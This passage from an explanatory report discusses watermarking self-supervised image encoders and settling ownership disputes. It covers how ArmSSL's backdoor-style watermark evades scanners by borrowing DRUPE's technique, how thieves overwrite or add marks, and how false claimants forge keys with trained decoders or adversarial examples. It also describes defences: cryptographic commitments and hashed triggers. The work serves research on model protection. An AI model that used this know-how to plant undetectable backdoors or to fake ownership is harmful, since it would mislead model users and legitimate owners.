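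ArmSSL mostly evades these scanners. DECREE flagged 8 of 64 marked encoders, and MMBD flagged at most 4 of 64 classifiers on any task. ArmSSL avoids detection by adapting a technique from DRUPE, the attack that makes triggered embeddings blend in with clean ones. Because honest owners and attackers now use the same method to evade the same scanners, a scanner that can detect DRUPE might well flag ArmSSL too.

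A user whose detector flags a backdoor in an encoder cannot tell from the weights whether it is a watermark or an attack, because the difference lies in what the supplier intends and discloses. A dishonest supplier could call any backdoor a watermark. Even if an honest supplier announces its watermark and lets a trusted third party test how it affects typical products, the encoder could still contain another backdoor.

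### Second marks and false claims

A thief can add their own mark to a stolen encoder. When Cong and colleagues applied SSLGuard twice to the same encoder, the newer key gave a watermark rate of at least 0.98 and the original still gave 1.00, so both parties could pass the check. Using BadEncoder to overwrite ArmSSL's mark also failed to remove it. Lv and colleagues argue that the dispute is easy to settle, because only the true owner can produce a version without the other party's mark.

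But a false claimant may not need to change the encoder at all. SSLGuard's decoder is part of the key, so someone could pick 100 pictures, choose any vector, and train a decoder to turn a competitor's embeddings of those pictures into that vector. The competitor's encoder would then pass the check. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes the same weakness in a mark for language models. If claimants can decide which answers count as 0 and which as 1 after seeing a model's answers, they can make the answers encode any message.

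The remedy is to fix the key in advance. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code computed from the key, and gets it timestamped. The code reveals nothing about the key, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the key. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key and a judge checks it against the code. This takes almost no effort and stops a thief from winning with a mark added after the theft.

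Timestamps do not stop every false claim. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an accuser who registers a key before the victim's model exists. The accuser fills the key with adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool neural networks. Such pictures often fool models trained separately for the same task, so they can pass as evidence that a later model is a copy. The attack worked against all five ownership schemes tested in the study, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

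Those schemes protect classifiers, but Lv and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier encoder mark that makes products give any wrong answer. An optimised patch that nobody had planted produced wrong answers 92.32% of the time, more often than the real mark did (89.01%). Lv and colleagues propose computing the trigger from the owner's name and a secret key with a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. A claimant could not then design a misleading patch and register it as a trigger, but could still try many keys and keep the one whose pattern best fooled public encoders. A random pattern is unlikely to work as well as an optimised one, though.
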